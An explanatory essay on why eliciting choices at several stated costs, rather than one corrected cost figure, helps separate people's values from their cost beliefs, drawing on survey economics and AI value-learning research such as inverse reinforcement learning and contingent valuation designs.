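# Eliciting Preferences at Several Stated Costs Instead of One Corrected Figure

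## Why ask about several costs instead of one corrected figure?

Eliciting preferences at several stated costs is a survey method in which respondents say what they would choose if an option cost $20, and then if it cost $40, $60 or $100. A simpler method gives every respondent one cost, presented as the truth, and asks for one choice. Both come from economics and opinion research, where investigators have long had to separate what people want from what they believe. The same difficulty arises for AI systems that learn human values from human choices, because a choice depends on both what someone thinks an option costs and how much they care about what it brings.

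Researchers call the attempt to build such systems value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes its most demanding form, in which the system infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, and then acts to maximize it. Copying people's choices is not enough, because the aim is to do better for them than they would by themselves. This makes errors more harmful, because a system that copies a mistaken refusal only repeats it, while a value learner that mistakes the refusal for a value will pursue that value in new settings, and with more skill than the person had.

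The best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from observed behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe to be its largest published real-world use, a model of travellers' preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The method assumes that people choose the actions they expect to turn out best. A driver who avoids a fast road may dislike it or may wrongly expect a queue, and the trip record is the same either way.

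### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose a person turns down a safety measure that they believe costs $100. They may care little about the risk, or they may care a good deal and would gladly pay $50, but not $100. The $100 is their cost belief, whether or not it is true, and the highest cost they would accept is their willingness to pay. Statisticians would call the two confounded, because the refusal depends on both and we can't tell from the refusal alone which is responsible.

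The usual model of choice in AI research makes the problem exact. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set it out under the name Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes choice c rises with the exponential of its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, from zero (random choice) to infinity (no errors at all). For a yes-or-no purchase, write v for willingness to pay and k for the cost belief, and give a refusal a utility of zero. The formula becomes:

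P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v − k)))

The model uses only the difference v − k, where v is what a person would pay and k is what they believe the cost to be. This difference is −$50 for a person who would pay $50 and believes the cost is $100, and also for a person who would pay $5 and believes the cost is $55. The model predicts the same behaviour from both, although the first person values the measure ten times as much as the second.

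Now suppose the true cost is $20 and the value learner assumes people know it. Given β and enough refusals by the first person, it infers that v − 20 = −50, which puts willingness to pay at minus $30. Someone willing to spend $50 on the measure therefore appears willing to pay to avoid it. Collecting more choices does not help, because the model treats human error as random noise that averages out, whereas a false belief about the cost pushes every choice in the same direction.

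Economists studied this problem well before the current wave of AI research. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had interpreted as a preference for fairness. Manski constructs six types of proposer by combining two utility functions, one purely selfish and one that gives equal weight to both players' payoffs, with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer an even split. Two of these are purely selfish and offer half because they expect smaller offers to be rejected too often.

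Manski concludes that researchers cannot separate people's preferences from their expectations by observing choices alone unless they make strong assumptions, and recommends asking people directly what they expect. The common assumption that people's beliefs are correct is often implausible, according to Manski, because ordinary people forming expectations face the same gaps in the evidence as the economists who study them.

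Some recent machine-learning work does not require that people already choose well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a person who starts out choosing badly and improves over time, and works out when an observer can and cannot infer the person's goals. But people usually need feedback to improve in this way. Someone who refuses a measure because they wrongly think it costs $100 never sees the bill, so they can go on refusing it for years.

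Cost beliefs also differ systematically across a population, which makes them harder to average out. Bechtel, Blossey and Michel (2026), in *Not in My Basement*, surveyed 2,377 Germans about the country's 2023 heating law, which aimed to phase out fossil-fuel heating in homes. One third of the respondents were homeowners with fossil-fuel heating, yet nearly half expected the law to affect them economically. Among voters of the far-right party AfD, 37% owned such a system and 60% reported being affected. A value learner given only these voters' opposition could easily attribute all of it to political values, when some of it may rest on costs they will never face. Their politics may also have produced the expectation, and the learner cannot determine the direction of influence from opposition figures alone.

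### What language models do with confounded choices

A careful enough learner might notice that the choices fit two explanations and avoid settling on either. Language models have not reliably done so. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used invented users whose choices always paired a moral value with a superficial trait. One user, for example, consistently preferred an AI agent that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that is just and uses informal language. Each model read 5, 20 or 40 such choices, then had to predict the user's next choice after the researchers had swapped the pairing, so that the harm-avoiding agent was informal and the just agent formal.

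A model that had learned the value would predict the harm-avoiding agent. Across nine models and about 105,000 trials, the predictions matched the value 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected by chance. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference. Explicitly telling the models to generalise the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

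The benchmark is only an analogy for the cost problem, since a formal tone is not a belief about cost. Its pairing was also perfect, which is rare in real data. The models learned only from examples in the prompt, without further training, and they included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which current models have long surpassed. A newer model may well guess better, but it would still be guessing, because the forty choices fit both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues broke the pairing only in the test questions, so their results do not show how well the models would have learned from examples that broke it too. Such examples would at least have contained the missing information. Asking someone questions at several stated costs is one way to collect it, because the cost changes while the person stays the same.

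### What each answer settles

In the example of the refusal at $100, experts might dispute the true cost of the safety measure, with some putting it at $20 and others at $60. The value learner can infer from the refusal that the person's willingness to pay is below $100, but only if it knows what the person believed the measure cost. The refusal sets no lower limit, so the person might be willing to pay $90 or nothing.

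One remedy is to tell the person that the measure costs $20 and ask again. If they say yes, the learner knows they would pay at least $20. But if the experts later settle on a cost of $60, the learner has to ask again, because someone who would pay up to $25 and someone who would pay up to $80 both accept at $20 but choose differently at $60.

The other remedy is to ask the question at hypothetical costs of $20, $40, $60 and $100, each called a cost scenario. If the answers are yes, yes, no and no, the switching point, where the person's answer changes from yes to no, is between $40 and $60. The four answers form a choice schedule, which the learner can use to look up the answer for its current estimate or a revised one.

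| What the value learner has | Willingness to pay | Choice if the cost is $20 | Choice if the cost is $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal, with a cost belief of $100 | Below $100 | Unknown | Unknown |
| That refusal, then a yes when told $20 | $20 to $100 | Yes | Unknown |
| That refusal, then a no when told $60 | Below $60 | Unknown | No |
| Yes, yes, no, no at $20, $40, $60, $100 | $40 to $60 | Yes | No |

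The schedule covers only the stated costs, so if the experts compromise on $50, we can't tell from the answers at $40 and $60 what this person would do. This interpretation also assumes that a stated cost changes only the option's price, which would need to be justified in a formal identification argument.

A single figure sometimes settles both cases, because anyone who says no at $20 would also say no at $60, and anyone who says yes at $60 would also say yes at $20. But one figure cannot identify the people whose willingness to pay falls between the two estimates, and theirs are the only choices that depend on which experts are right. Told $20, they say yes, as does everyone who would pay more than $60, and told $60, they say no, as does everyone who would not pay even $20.

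### How researchers correct a cost belief

Economists have a standard procedure for supplying one corrected figure, the information-provision experiment. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews its use across economics. In a typical version, the researcher asks all respondents what they believe, gives a random half the accurate figure, then asks everyone the question of interest. Because the half is chosen at random, the researcher can attribute a difference between the two groups' answers to the figure. The researcher measures beliefs first because a correction moves people who guessed too high and people who guessed too low in opposite directions, so the average effect can be near zero. Haaland and colleagues also advise asking respondents at the end how credible they found the information.

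A German study of carbon pricing, a charge on fuels for each tonne of carbon dioxide they release, illustrates the procedure. Behringer, Endres and Korsinnek (2025), in *Cost Perceptions and the Support for Carbon Pricing*, surveyed 4,759 adults in January and February 2024 and analysed responses from 3,254. Respondents first rated how acceptable they found paying a carbon price, on a five-point scale. They then estimated how much it added to their household's yearly costs. One randomly assigned group estimated this at the price then in force, €45 per tonne, and the other at a projected price of €200. Half of each group then saw a figure for their own household, which the researchers calculated from its size, living space, heating fuel and driving. Finally, everyone rated acceptability again.

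| | At €45 per tonne | At €200 per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Average believed yearly cost | €403 | €568 |
| Average calculated yearly cost | €197 | €864 |
| Respondents who guessed too high | 64% | 28% |
| Respondents who guessed too low | 35% | 72% |
| Effect of the personal figure on the five-point rating | +0.16 | −0.31 |

At €45, the personal figure raised the probability that a respondent found carbon pricing acceptable by 4.5 percentage points. At €200, it raised the probability of finding it unacceptable by 9.6 points. These averages include people who moved in opposite directions. In the €45 group, as expected, people who had guessed too high moved up by 0.37 points on the scale and people who had guessed too low moved down by 0.23.

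This is good evidence that cost beliefs cause part of the opposition. A value learner that took the original ratings at face value would have misjudged many people's preferences, and in different directions depending on the price. But the study doesn't provide a choice schedule, because each person who received a correction saw only one figure. We can't tell from anyone's ratings how high the cost could go before they changed their mind. The two carbon prices are also different policies, not competing estimates of one cost, so the results illustrate how ratings depend on the stated figure but don't reproduce the $20 and $60 dispute.

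Correcting people's beliefs about cost does not always change their answers. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann (2025), in *Public Support for Environmental Regulation*, gave German property owners comprehensive information about the costs, requirements and timetable of the heating law. The owners' factual knowledge improved, but the information had no significant effect on their support for the law or on the heating technology they intended to adopt. Cost may still have mattered to some of these owners, although the paper's subtitle, *When Ideology Trumps Knowledge*, suggests otherwise. In the worked example, a person with a switching point between $40 and $60 refuses when they believe the cost is $100 and still refuses after a correction to $60, even though cost is their only reason for refusing. Asking about $20 and $40 as well would reveal this.

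### The case for one figure, and where it fails

A single figure has advantages. It takes one sentence to state and one question to follow up, which fits the advice of Haaland and colleagues that information should be short and neutrally worded. It also resembles decisions outside the survey, where a shopper sees one price and chooses whether to buy. Haaland and colleagues warn that people may find it hard to think about hypothetical scenarios and may put in less effort. Respondents may also read more into a scenario than the researcher intended, for instance by imagining that a $100 safety measure works better than a $20 one. Where the cost is settled and unlikely to change, extra scenarios add work but little benefit. A government that wants to know how a leaflet with one number in it would affect public opinion should test that number.

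When the cost is uncertain, someone has to choose which figure to state. In the worked example, the question writer chooses between $20 and $60 before anyone has answered. A survey at $20 will record at least as much support as one at $60, so the writer's choice carries over into a value learner trained on the answers. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling half the sample $20 and the other half $60, which shows the population's support at both costs but still gives only one answer per person. Asking each person about several costs postpones the choice until the learner uses an estimate, though someone must still make it then.

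Respondents may also refuse to believe the figure. Douenne reports that a carbon tax in France with its revenue paid back to households would have left 70% of them better off financially, but only 10% supported it. In *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), the study's published version, opponents of the tax tended to discard favourable information about it. The German carbon-price figures met less resistance, with 15% of those who saw one calling it implausible. If respondents keep their old belief about the cost without saying so, the learner will record their answers under the wrong cost. Asking them to suppose that the cost is $20 should help because they don't have to believe it, though their own beliefs can still affect their answers.

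A corrected figure can also go out of date. Germany had announced a carbon price of €40 per tonne for 2024, but the price that took effect that January was €45. Behringer and colleagues told part of their sample that projections suggested €200 by 2027, when a European trading system was due to replace the national scheme. By May 2026, that system was due to become fully operational in 2028, according to Bohmann, Felder and colleagues (2026), in *Information, Justice and Public Support for Carbon Tax-and-Dividend Policies*. Each such change makes answers tied to one figure less useful, and researchers cannot work out afterwards how the same people would have responded to a different one.

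Bohmann and colleagues combined the two approaches. Each of their 6,870 German respondents judged four versions of a carbon price, at €45 and at €200 per tonne, with either 20% or 80% of the revenue returned to the public in equal payments. Randomly chosen groups also saw estimates of their household's net cost. When the policy returned 80% of the revenue, these estimates raised support among people who had feared a higher cost and did not reduce it among people who had expected a lower one. When it returned 20%, they could reduce support in the latter group. If the real price settles at €120, people who gave the same answer at €45 and €200 probably don't need a second interview. For the others, the study shows only that their answer changes somewhere in that €155 range.

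## What do choices at stated costs reveal about values?

Reading someone's willingness to pay off a choice schedule depends on a model of how people answer, and a simple one has four parts. Let b be the value a person puts on the benefit, w the weight they give to each dollar of cost, k their cost belief, and e the noise in the decision, such as a passing mood or a misread word. The person says yes when

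b − wk + e > 0

Willingness to pay is b/w, the cost at which the benefit (b) equals the burden of paying (w per dollar). Separating b from w matters because people can agree on one and differ on the other. Someone with b = 4 and w = 0.1 would pay $40. A richer person who values the benefit equally but minds losing a dollar half as much has w = 0.05 and would pay $80. A value learner that measured how much people care about safety by their willingness to pay would rate the richer person as caring twice as much.

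As in the Boltzmann model, choices alone reveal only a difference, here b − wk, so a false belief about cost can be mistaken for a low value. A researcher who guesses wrongly about people's beliefs can also fail to detect w. In Manski's example, a researcher studying how long young people stay in education assumes that they consider their own ability when predicting what a degree will earn them. If they don't, the researcher may wrongly conclude from their choices that they are indifferent to earnings.

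### Replacing the belief with a stated cost

A survey can put a known number, c, in place of the unknown k. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which produces the S-shaped curve of the Boltzmann model, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = b − wc

where P is the probability of a yes. Suppose that in a large group of people with the same values, 88% say yes at $20 and 12% say yes at $60. The left-hand side is then about 2 at $20 and about −2 at $60. It falls by 4 over $40, so w is 0.1, b is 4 and willingness to pay is $40. The cost belief has dropped out of the calculation, and the respondents may believe anything they like about the real price. The unit of b and w is arbitrary, because doubling both along with the noise leaves every answer unchanged, but the ratio b/w is in dollars and doesn't depend on the unit.

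Economists have long wanted this kind of data. In his original 1938 theory of inferring preferences from choices, Paul Samuelson imagined observing one person choose at many different prices. Manski calls this more a thought experiment than a practical proposal, since researchers rarely have such records for a single person. Researchers can create these records by asking one person hypothetical questions at several prices.

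Researchers could instead measure k without changing it. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, explain how this helps, using a model of saving for retirement. People who save little may be impatient or may expect a generous state pension, and a researcher who has asked what pension they expect needs fewer assumptions to tell which. With costs, however, people who hold different beliefs may also have different values, as the German voters who overestimated their exposure to the heating law probably did. Assigning costs at random avoids this problem because the assigned cost is unrelated to the respondent's values.

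The calculation still depends on respondents accepting the figure they are told to assume, so that they answer at c and not at some mixture of c and their old belief. It also depends on b staying the same when c changes. This second requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because no question describes an option completely.

### What the scenario leaves out

A person who is asked whether they would pay $60 for a safety measure doesn't know whether the installer will need them at home for a day or whether their car will break down that month. They will know both when the real decision comes. Manski (1999) argues in *Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios* that answers to such questions therefore mix preferences with expectations about whatever the question omitted. More careful drafting can't entirely solve this problem. Weber (1999) observes in *Commentary on "Analysis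 of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"* that real decisions have so rich a context that any scenario a researcher describes is bound to be incomplete.

Manski proposes asking for a probability from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. Two people who both refuse to pay $60 might put their chances of paying at 45% and 2%. An unstated detail could easily change the first person's decision, but hardly anything would change the second's. Economists call uncertainty about such details resolvable, because the person expects to learn them before choosing. In the model, e now stands mostly for facts the respondent hasn't learned yet, and one person can report the 88% and 12% that previously required a group of respondents.

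Manski analysed ideal respondents, who recognise that their choice may depend on things they don't yet know and who answer honestly and coherently. His analysis gives an upper limit on what such answers can predict. *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (Méango, 2023) allows that real respondents may misjudge how the uncertainty will turn out, or may see the options differently when the time comes.

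Someone who puts their chance of paying $60 for a measure at 30% also puts a 70% chance on it proving to be worth less than $60 to them once they have the details. Varying the cost therefore traces out the range of what the measure might be worth to them. *Just Ask Them Twice* (Méango and Girsberger, 2023) proves that if researchers assign the scenarios at random, one such answer per person is enough to map how strongly people across a population favour one option over another, and two are enough to map what they would pay for a change in a single feature. Earlier studies had asked each person up to 42 questions. The proof doesn't assume logistic noise, but it covers only the range of costs used in the survey, and it recovers the spread of values in the population, not the values of any particular individual.

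Méango and Girsberger applied the method to students at two highly selective universities in Côte d'Ivoire, who said how likely they would be to choose a public or a private job. The scenarios stated the wage, the hours, the risk of dismissal and the chance of promotion. Even at identical wages, students at one end of the range favoured one sector by about 60% of the average public wage, and students at the other end favoured the opposite sector by about 69%. These gaps are an example of Manski's mixture, because they include both how much the students like each kind of work and what they expect of each sector in respects the question didn't mention.

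Survey evidence casts doubt on the assumption of logistic noise. On a logistic curve, the distance from a 50% chance to a 10% chance is exactly twice the distance from 50% to 25%, so a person whose chance of paying drops from 50% to 25% when the cost rises by $11 must reach 10% when it rises by $22. Méango (2025), in *Is the distribution of resolvable uncertainty Type I extreme value?*, turned this property into a statistical test and applied it to four surveys, on jobs in New York and Côte d'Ivoire, moving house in the United States and enrolling at Arizona State University. In all four, the test rejected the combination of logistic noise and a straight-line formula such as b − wc, so either assumption could be wrong.

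The failure affects the conclusions about values. Méango's less restrictive method implies that most women in the New York sample would give up between nothing and 2% of their earnings to avoid an extra hour of work. The usual logistic method gives a wider spread, with some women appearing to want the extra hour at the same pay. A value learner would do well to keep the original answers as well as any curve fitted to them, since a better method may later lead to a different interpretation of them.

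Other researchers have compared probabilities with ordinary choices. Herriges, Bhattacharjee and Kling (2011), in *Capturing preferences under incomplete scenarios using elicited choice probabilities*, ran the first such test on a split sample, in which some respondents made choices and others gave probabilities. The two formats produced similar patterns of preference but different magnitudes. Kettlewell, Walker and Yoo (2024), in *Alternative Models of Preference Heterogeneity for Elicited Choice Probabilities*, point out that the study analysed the two sets of answers with different statistical models, which could explain part of the difference. They used comparable models in a survey about alternative-fuel cars in Australia and again found broad agreement. Where the formats differed, the probabilities often looked better. Only the probabilities showed a dislike of cars that run on liquid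 petroleum gas, which fits how the market has behaved since the survey.

This is decent evidence that people can answer in probabilities and that little is lost by asking them to. It doesn't show that their answers are unaffected by expectations about omitted details, because both formats left out the same details.

### "Suppose it cost $100" and "suppose you learned that it costs $100"

Expectations about omitted details do little harm if they stay the same at every stated cost. Someone who expects to lose a day to the installer will be less willing to pay at both $20 and $100, but their answers still show how the cost itself affects their choice. Expectations do more harm when they change with the stated cost. Méango calls this the fill-in problem and notes that it makes a feature's effect on preferences indistinguishable from its effect on beliefs.

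A stated cost may change what respondents believe about the measure itself, depending partly on how they read the word "suppose". Under an all-else-same reading, the measure is exactly as described and only the price differs. Under a news reading, respondents imagine learning that the measure costs $100 and consider what sort of measure would cost that much. They might infer that it is better made, that it protects more people, or that the agency behind it wastes money.

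Suppose a person would pay $40 for the measure as described. The table shows where their answer changes from yes to no if they also draw conclusions from the price.

| What each dollar of stated cost suggests | Value of the benefit at cost c | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40 | $40 |
| 50 cents' worth of extra benefit | $40 + 0.5c | $80 |
| 50 cents' worth less benefit | $40 − 0.5c | About $27 |

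The person's values are the same in every row. If each extra dollar in the price led them to expect more than a dollar of extra benefit, they would grow more eager as the price rose and never switch to no.

Wine researchers have studied price as a signal of quality because buyers often have little else to judge by. *Modelling choice when price is a cue for quality*, a study of Chinese wine buyers, describes price as raising the quality people expect but also straining their budget. The study corrects for this by estimating expected quality as a separate, unobserved variable. In *Price as a Signal of Product Quality*, Mastrobuoni, Peracchi and Tetenov (2014) instead separated the effects by asking amateur tasters who had tried four wines which they preferred and which they would buy. Price can affect the first answer only by changing how good the wine seems, but the second also reflects the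 taster's budget. A cost survey could similarly ask respondents, at each stated cost, how well they think the measure works.

The most thorough evidence on such inferences comes from political science. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, require that changing the feature of interest in a scenario leave every respondent's beliefs about the background unchanged. They tested this condition on 3,080 Americans who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. They randomly described the country as a democracy or not, then asked what it had been like ten years earlier on ten other characteristics, including its religion, wealth and trade with the United States. With the basic wording, the label shifted beliefs about all ten. People told that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it rich, Christian and allied with the United States,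 as real democracies more often are.

The researchers then compared three remedies. Telling respondents that the situation was general, not about a particular country, made no real difference. Adding details about alliances, trade and military strength reduced inferences about those and closely related subjects, but not about others. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided the outcome. An assassin shot at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other the president survived. Whether the shot was fatal is unrelated to a country's religion or oil reserves, so respondents had less reason to draw conclusions about them.

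The first result suggests that the words "all else the same" may not be enough. But the instruction that failed was vaguer than that, so a sentence stating that the measure, its quality and its provider are identical at every price might work better, at least for the things it names. To adapt the chance-based remedy to costs, the survey could say that every household receives the same measure and that a random draw decides how much of the bill a subsidy covers.

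Such a draw needs careful wording. When Dafoe and colleagues tried a lottery for places in a company's free childcare centre, respondents still made some of the unwanted inferences. They suspect that respondents who lost the lottery imagined fewer places than those who won. Respondents told that they drew the $100 share might likewise imagine a less generous subsidy, unless the question gives the odds. But this concern can be exaggerated. In the nuclear-weapons experiment, all three versions of the story led to the conclusion that people are less willing to attack a democracy, although the estimated effect was somewhat larger when chance decided.

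The right reading for a value learner depends on how it will use the answer. A government about to announce a price needs the news reading, because the public will draw its own conclusions from the announcement. A learner deciding on someone's behalf usually needs the all-else-same reading, because it may have much better evidence than the respondent about whether the $100 version works and can apply that evidence itself. If the respondent already values the measure less because they suspect waste, the learner will repeat the original mistake by treating their guess about the provider as part of their values.

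### Other kinds of cost, and values that depend on cost

So far every cost has been a sum of money paid by the respondent. A safety measure may also take time, carry risks of its own or send the bill to someone else, and each of these needs its own weight:

b − w₁(money) − w₂(delay) − w₃(risk)

To estimate the weights separately, the survey has to vary the costs separately. If the more expensive version is always slower, nobody can tell whether respondents dislike the price or the delay. The Arizona survey that Méango reanalysed did this in April 2020 by asking roughly 1,500 students how likely they were to enrol under various combinations of college cost, remote teaching, limits on campus social life and the spread of COVID-19.

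Answers can also depend on who pays, because the weight a respondent gives to another person's money is itself a value. A respondent might be willing to pay $60 themselves but object to charging a poorer neighbour the same amount. If the question says only that the measure costs $60 per household, some people will picture their own bill and others the neighbour's. The weight a respondent gives to each dollar can also change as the sum grows. Someone with $50 to spare each month may hardly notice $20 but be unable to pay $100, in which case their answers at two costs don't determine their answer at a third.

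Some values have no switching point. A person asked how large a saving would persuade them to let a developer build over a burial ground may refuse at every figure. Fitting the formula to identical answers gives a weight on cost near zero, and dividing b by that weight gives an enormous or meaningless willingness to pay. The person may be refusing on principle, have a price beyond the range of the question, or have stopped reading the figures. The schedule cannot distinguish these explanations. Asking the person for a reason might distinguish them, and so would offering a much larger sum if the person accepted it.

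In other cases the cost is part of what the person values. Someone may be glad to give up a Saturday for a charity but think less of the gesture if it took five minutes, or do a favour for free but refuse to do it for $20. Here b changes with c even though the respondent has inferred nothing about quality, and no wording can or should prevent it. Their answers still record what they would choose at each cost. A learner can use those answers as they are, but it can't divide them into a fixed value and a separate burden.

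### Does the question create the preference?

All of this assumes that the respondent already has a preference when asked. In AI alignment, the idea closest to the choice schedule comes from Stuart Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences*. Armstrong observes that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in writing isn't thinking about politics or music, but could say what they prefer if a friend asked. Armstrong describes a hypothetical as a short intervention, such as a question or an email, that makes a person imagine a situation and judge one version of it better than another.

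A one-step hypothetical raises an issue the person hasn't considered before. Armstrong's example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers discovered a tribe of them. The question must be short and the first of its kind in a brief period, perhaps a week. These limits keep the AI from changing the person while supposedly consulting them. The aim is to learn what people would think when they first meet a new problem, not what they would think if they were cleverer.

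A question about paying $60 for an unfamiliar safety measure fits this description well, as does an objection from a reader named Avturchin. Avturchin suggested that the question may force a choice rather than reveal a hidden preference, and that the person then defends the choice to stay consistent. Avturchin could imagine giving a random answer about the Neanderthals and afterwards finding reasons why it had to be right.

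Armstrong replied that the truth is "a bit of both". Answers to one-step hypotheticals will contradict each other when the phrasing or timing changes, more often than answers to everyday questions do. But they won't be completely random, and the pattern of contradictions is informative. Armstrong considered later rationalisation beside the point, because the AI would mostly estimate how people would respond rather than put all these questions to them.

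The first part of the reply also applies to stated costs. If a respondent's answer at $60 depends on whether the question mentions the risk before or after the price, the learner can tell that the respondent's preference is weak or unformed and give it less weight. The part about rationalisation doesn't apply, because a cost survey does question respondents. Someone who picks an arbitrary answer at $20 can keep the other three consistent with it, producing a tidy schedule with a clear switching point. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that the preference existed before the survey.

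Manski's ideal respondents know what they want and lack only information about the world, whereas Avturchin worries about people who haven't yet decided what they want. Both groups might say 50%, so Manski's probabilities don't distinguish them either. Repeating the question some weeks later, in different words, would be a better test.

Armstrong's condition that each question be asked first also conflicts with asking one person about four costs, because only one of the four questions can be first. Giving each respondent a single, randomly chosen cost would meet the condition, but a learner acting for one person would then have no schedule for that person.

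## How can the questions be asked?

Giving each respondent a single, randomly chosen cost is the simplest of six common designs. *Can Alternative Non-Market Value Elicitation Methods Reveal the Same Values?* (Vossler and Zawojska, 2018) compared four of the six in an experiment. First, 410 students at the University of Tennessee earned $15 to $25 each by doing simple tasks. In sessions of 16 to 24, they then voted on whether to pay for planting 160 trees in the Mississippi River Valley. If more than half the students in a session voted yes, the project went ahead and they all paid for it.

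### One random cost per person

In the simplest version, each student saw one randomly chosen cost between $1 and $6 and said whether they favoured the project at that cost. At $1, 79% voted yes. The share fell to 73% at $2, 62% at $3, 50% at $4, 33% at $5 and 25% at $6. Random assignment should make the six groups' values similar on average, so the six percentages form a choice schedule for the population.

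The votes don't show how any individual student would have voted at other costs. Someone who voted yes at $3 might have refused at $4 or accepted at $20. Even the population's average willingness to pay depends on assumptions about costs that nobody saw. A cautious calculation treats everyone whose limit is between $3 and $4 as willing to pay only $3, and everyone who would accept $6 as willing to pay exactly $6, which gives an average of $3.22. Vossler and Zawojska instead assumed that people's limits follow a bell-shaped curve, and estimated about $3.90.

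Field surveys are often messier. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 120 data sets from 51 published studies that used this design. In 22% of the comparisons between costs, a larger share of people said yes at the higher cost, which can happen by chance when few people see each cost. On average, about 23% still said yes at the highest cost, so the surveys didn't find the most that many people would pay. In 21 of the data sets, a standard logistic estimate of average willingness to pay was negative. A value learner should consider whether the model is wrong before concluding that people would pay to avoid the good.

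### A list of costs

A price list, which survey researchers call a payment card, shows one person several costs at once. For the safety measure, researchers might ask, "Would you want the measure if it cost you each of these amounts?" and list $0, $20, $40, $60 and $100, each with yes and no boxes. Each person's answers form a schedule of whether they would want the measure at each cost.

In the tree-planting experiment, 94 students voted at 11 costs, from $0 to $10, on a single screen. At $0, 17% of the students voted no, so cost can't explain their refusals. Without the $0 row, a value learner would have grouped these students with people who would pay a few cents. Another 13% still voted yes at $10, so their limits are unknown.

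A list can also reveal people who vote no at $3 and yes at $5, which asking each person about a single random cost cannot do. These people may have misread the question or taken a higher price as a sign of a better project. But respondents see the whole list before they answer, and its layout can influence them. In a national survey about preventing oil-spill damage, Skeie, Lindhjem and colleagues, in *How Sensitive Are Environmental Values to Payment Card Design in Contingent Valuation?*, found that different layouts changed average willingness to pay by up to 43%.

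### A second cost after the first

A survey can narrow down a person's limit with fewer questions by choosing the second cost based on the first answer. An interviewer might ask whether the respondent would pay $40 for the safety measure. If the respondent says yes, the interviewer then asks about $60. If the respondent says no, the interviewer asks about $20. The two questions sort respondents into four groups, with limits below $20, between $20 and $40, between $40 and $60, or above $60. Economists call this the double-bounded format.

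The second question usually comes as a surprise, and people may answer it in a different frame of mind from the first. Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello (2001), in *One-and-One-Half Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, collect several explanations. Someone who has just agreed to $40 may see $60 as a price increase and resent it. Someone who refused $40 may suspect that the $20 version is inferior. Others may think the price is negotiable and say no to push it down. Cameron and Quiggin (1994), in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, found that the values implied by the first and second answers are closely correlated but not identical. A learner that treats both answers as evidence of one fixed limit can therefore misjudge that limit.

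Cooper and colleagues proposed announcing the range of costs at the start. The interviewer says that the measure will cost somewhere between $20 and $60, picks one of the two figures at random and asks about it. The other figure follows only if the first answer leaves it open:

| First cost | Answer | Next step | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | No | Stop | Below $20 |
| $20 | Yes | Ask about $60 | $20 to $60, or above $60 |
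| $60 | Yes | Stop | Above $60 |
| $60 | No | Ask about $20 | $20 to $60, or below $20 |

This is called the one-and-one-half-bound format because a second question is needed about half the time. It suits the dispute between experts who put the cost at $20 and experts who put it at $60, because the announcement is true and the answers identify everyone whose choice depends on which experts are right. The answers don't show where in the range those people's limits fall.

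Cooper and colleagues also calculated how much information the shorter format loses. They used a standard measure of how precisely a survey locates a logistic curve, with each format at its best possible costs. A single question scores 0.051, the announced range 0.211 and the full double-bounded format 0.287, so announcing the range keeps 68% of the full format's improvement over a single question. Choosing the best costs requires some idea of the answer beforehand. For the earlier group with a willingness to pay of $40 and a weight of 0.1 on each dollar, the best range would be about $25 to $55.

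A field test at a Sicilian nature reserve also compared the two formats by asking departing visitors whether they would buy an admission ticket at various prices. Answers were more consistent when visitors knew the price range in advance. But Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009), in *Procedural Invariance Testing of the One-and-One-Half-Bound Dichotomous Choice Elicitation Method*, later found that the format with the announced range fails important tests of whether answers stay the same when only the procedure changes.

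### Naming the switching point

An open-ended question asks for the number directly: "What is the most you would pay and still want the measure?" If someone answers $45, the learner can fill in the whole schedule, with a yes at every cost up to $45 and a no at every cost above it. This assumes the person has only one switching point.

The answer to an open-ended question looks more precise than it is. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, asked residents of Warsaw how much extra tax they would pay each year for solar panels in the city's public spaces. About half gave a figure such as 50, 100 or 200 zloty, and more than 80% gave a round number. A person who says 100 may mean anything from 80 to 130. Most people have more practice at accepting or refusing prices than at naming them. Bateman and colleagues (1995), in *Elicitation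 and Truncation Effects in Contingent Valuation Studies*, described the uncertainty that open-ended questions create as a major concern.

### Giving a probability at each cost

Researchers can also ask Manski's probability question at each cost: "If the measure cost $60, what is the chance, from 0 to 100, that you would pay for it?" Suppose someone answers 95% at $20, 70% at $40, 30% at $60 and 5% at $100. The drop from 70% to 30% means they see a 40% chance that the measure will prove worth between $40 and $60 to them. A yes-or-no list would have shown that they switched from yes to no between $40 and $60, but not how sure they were.

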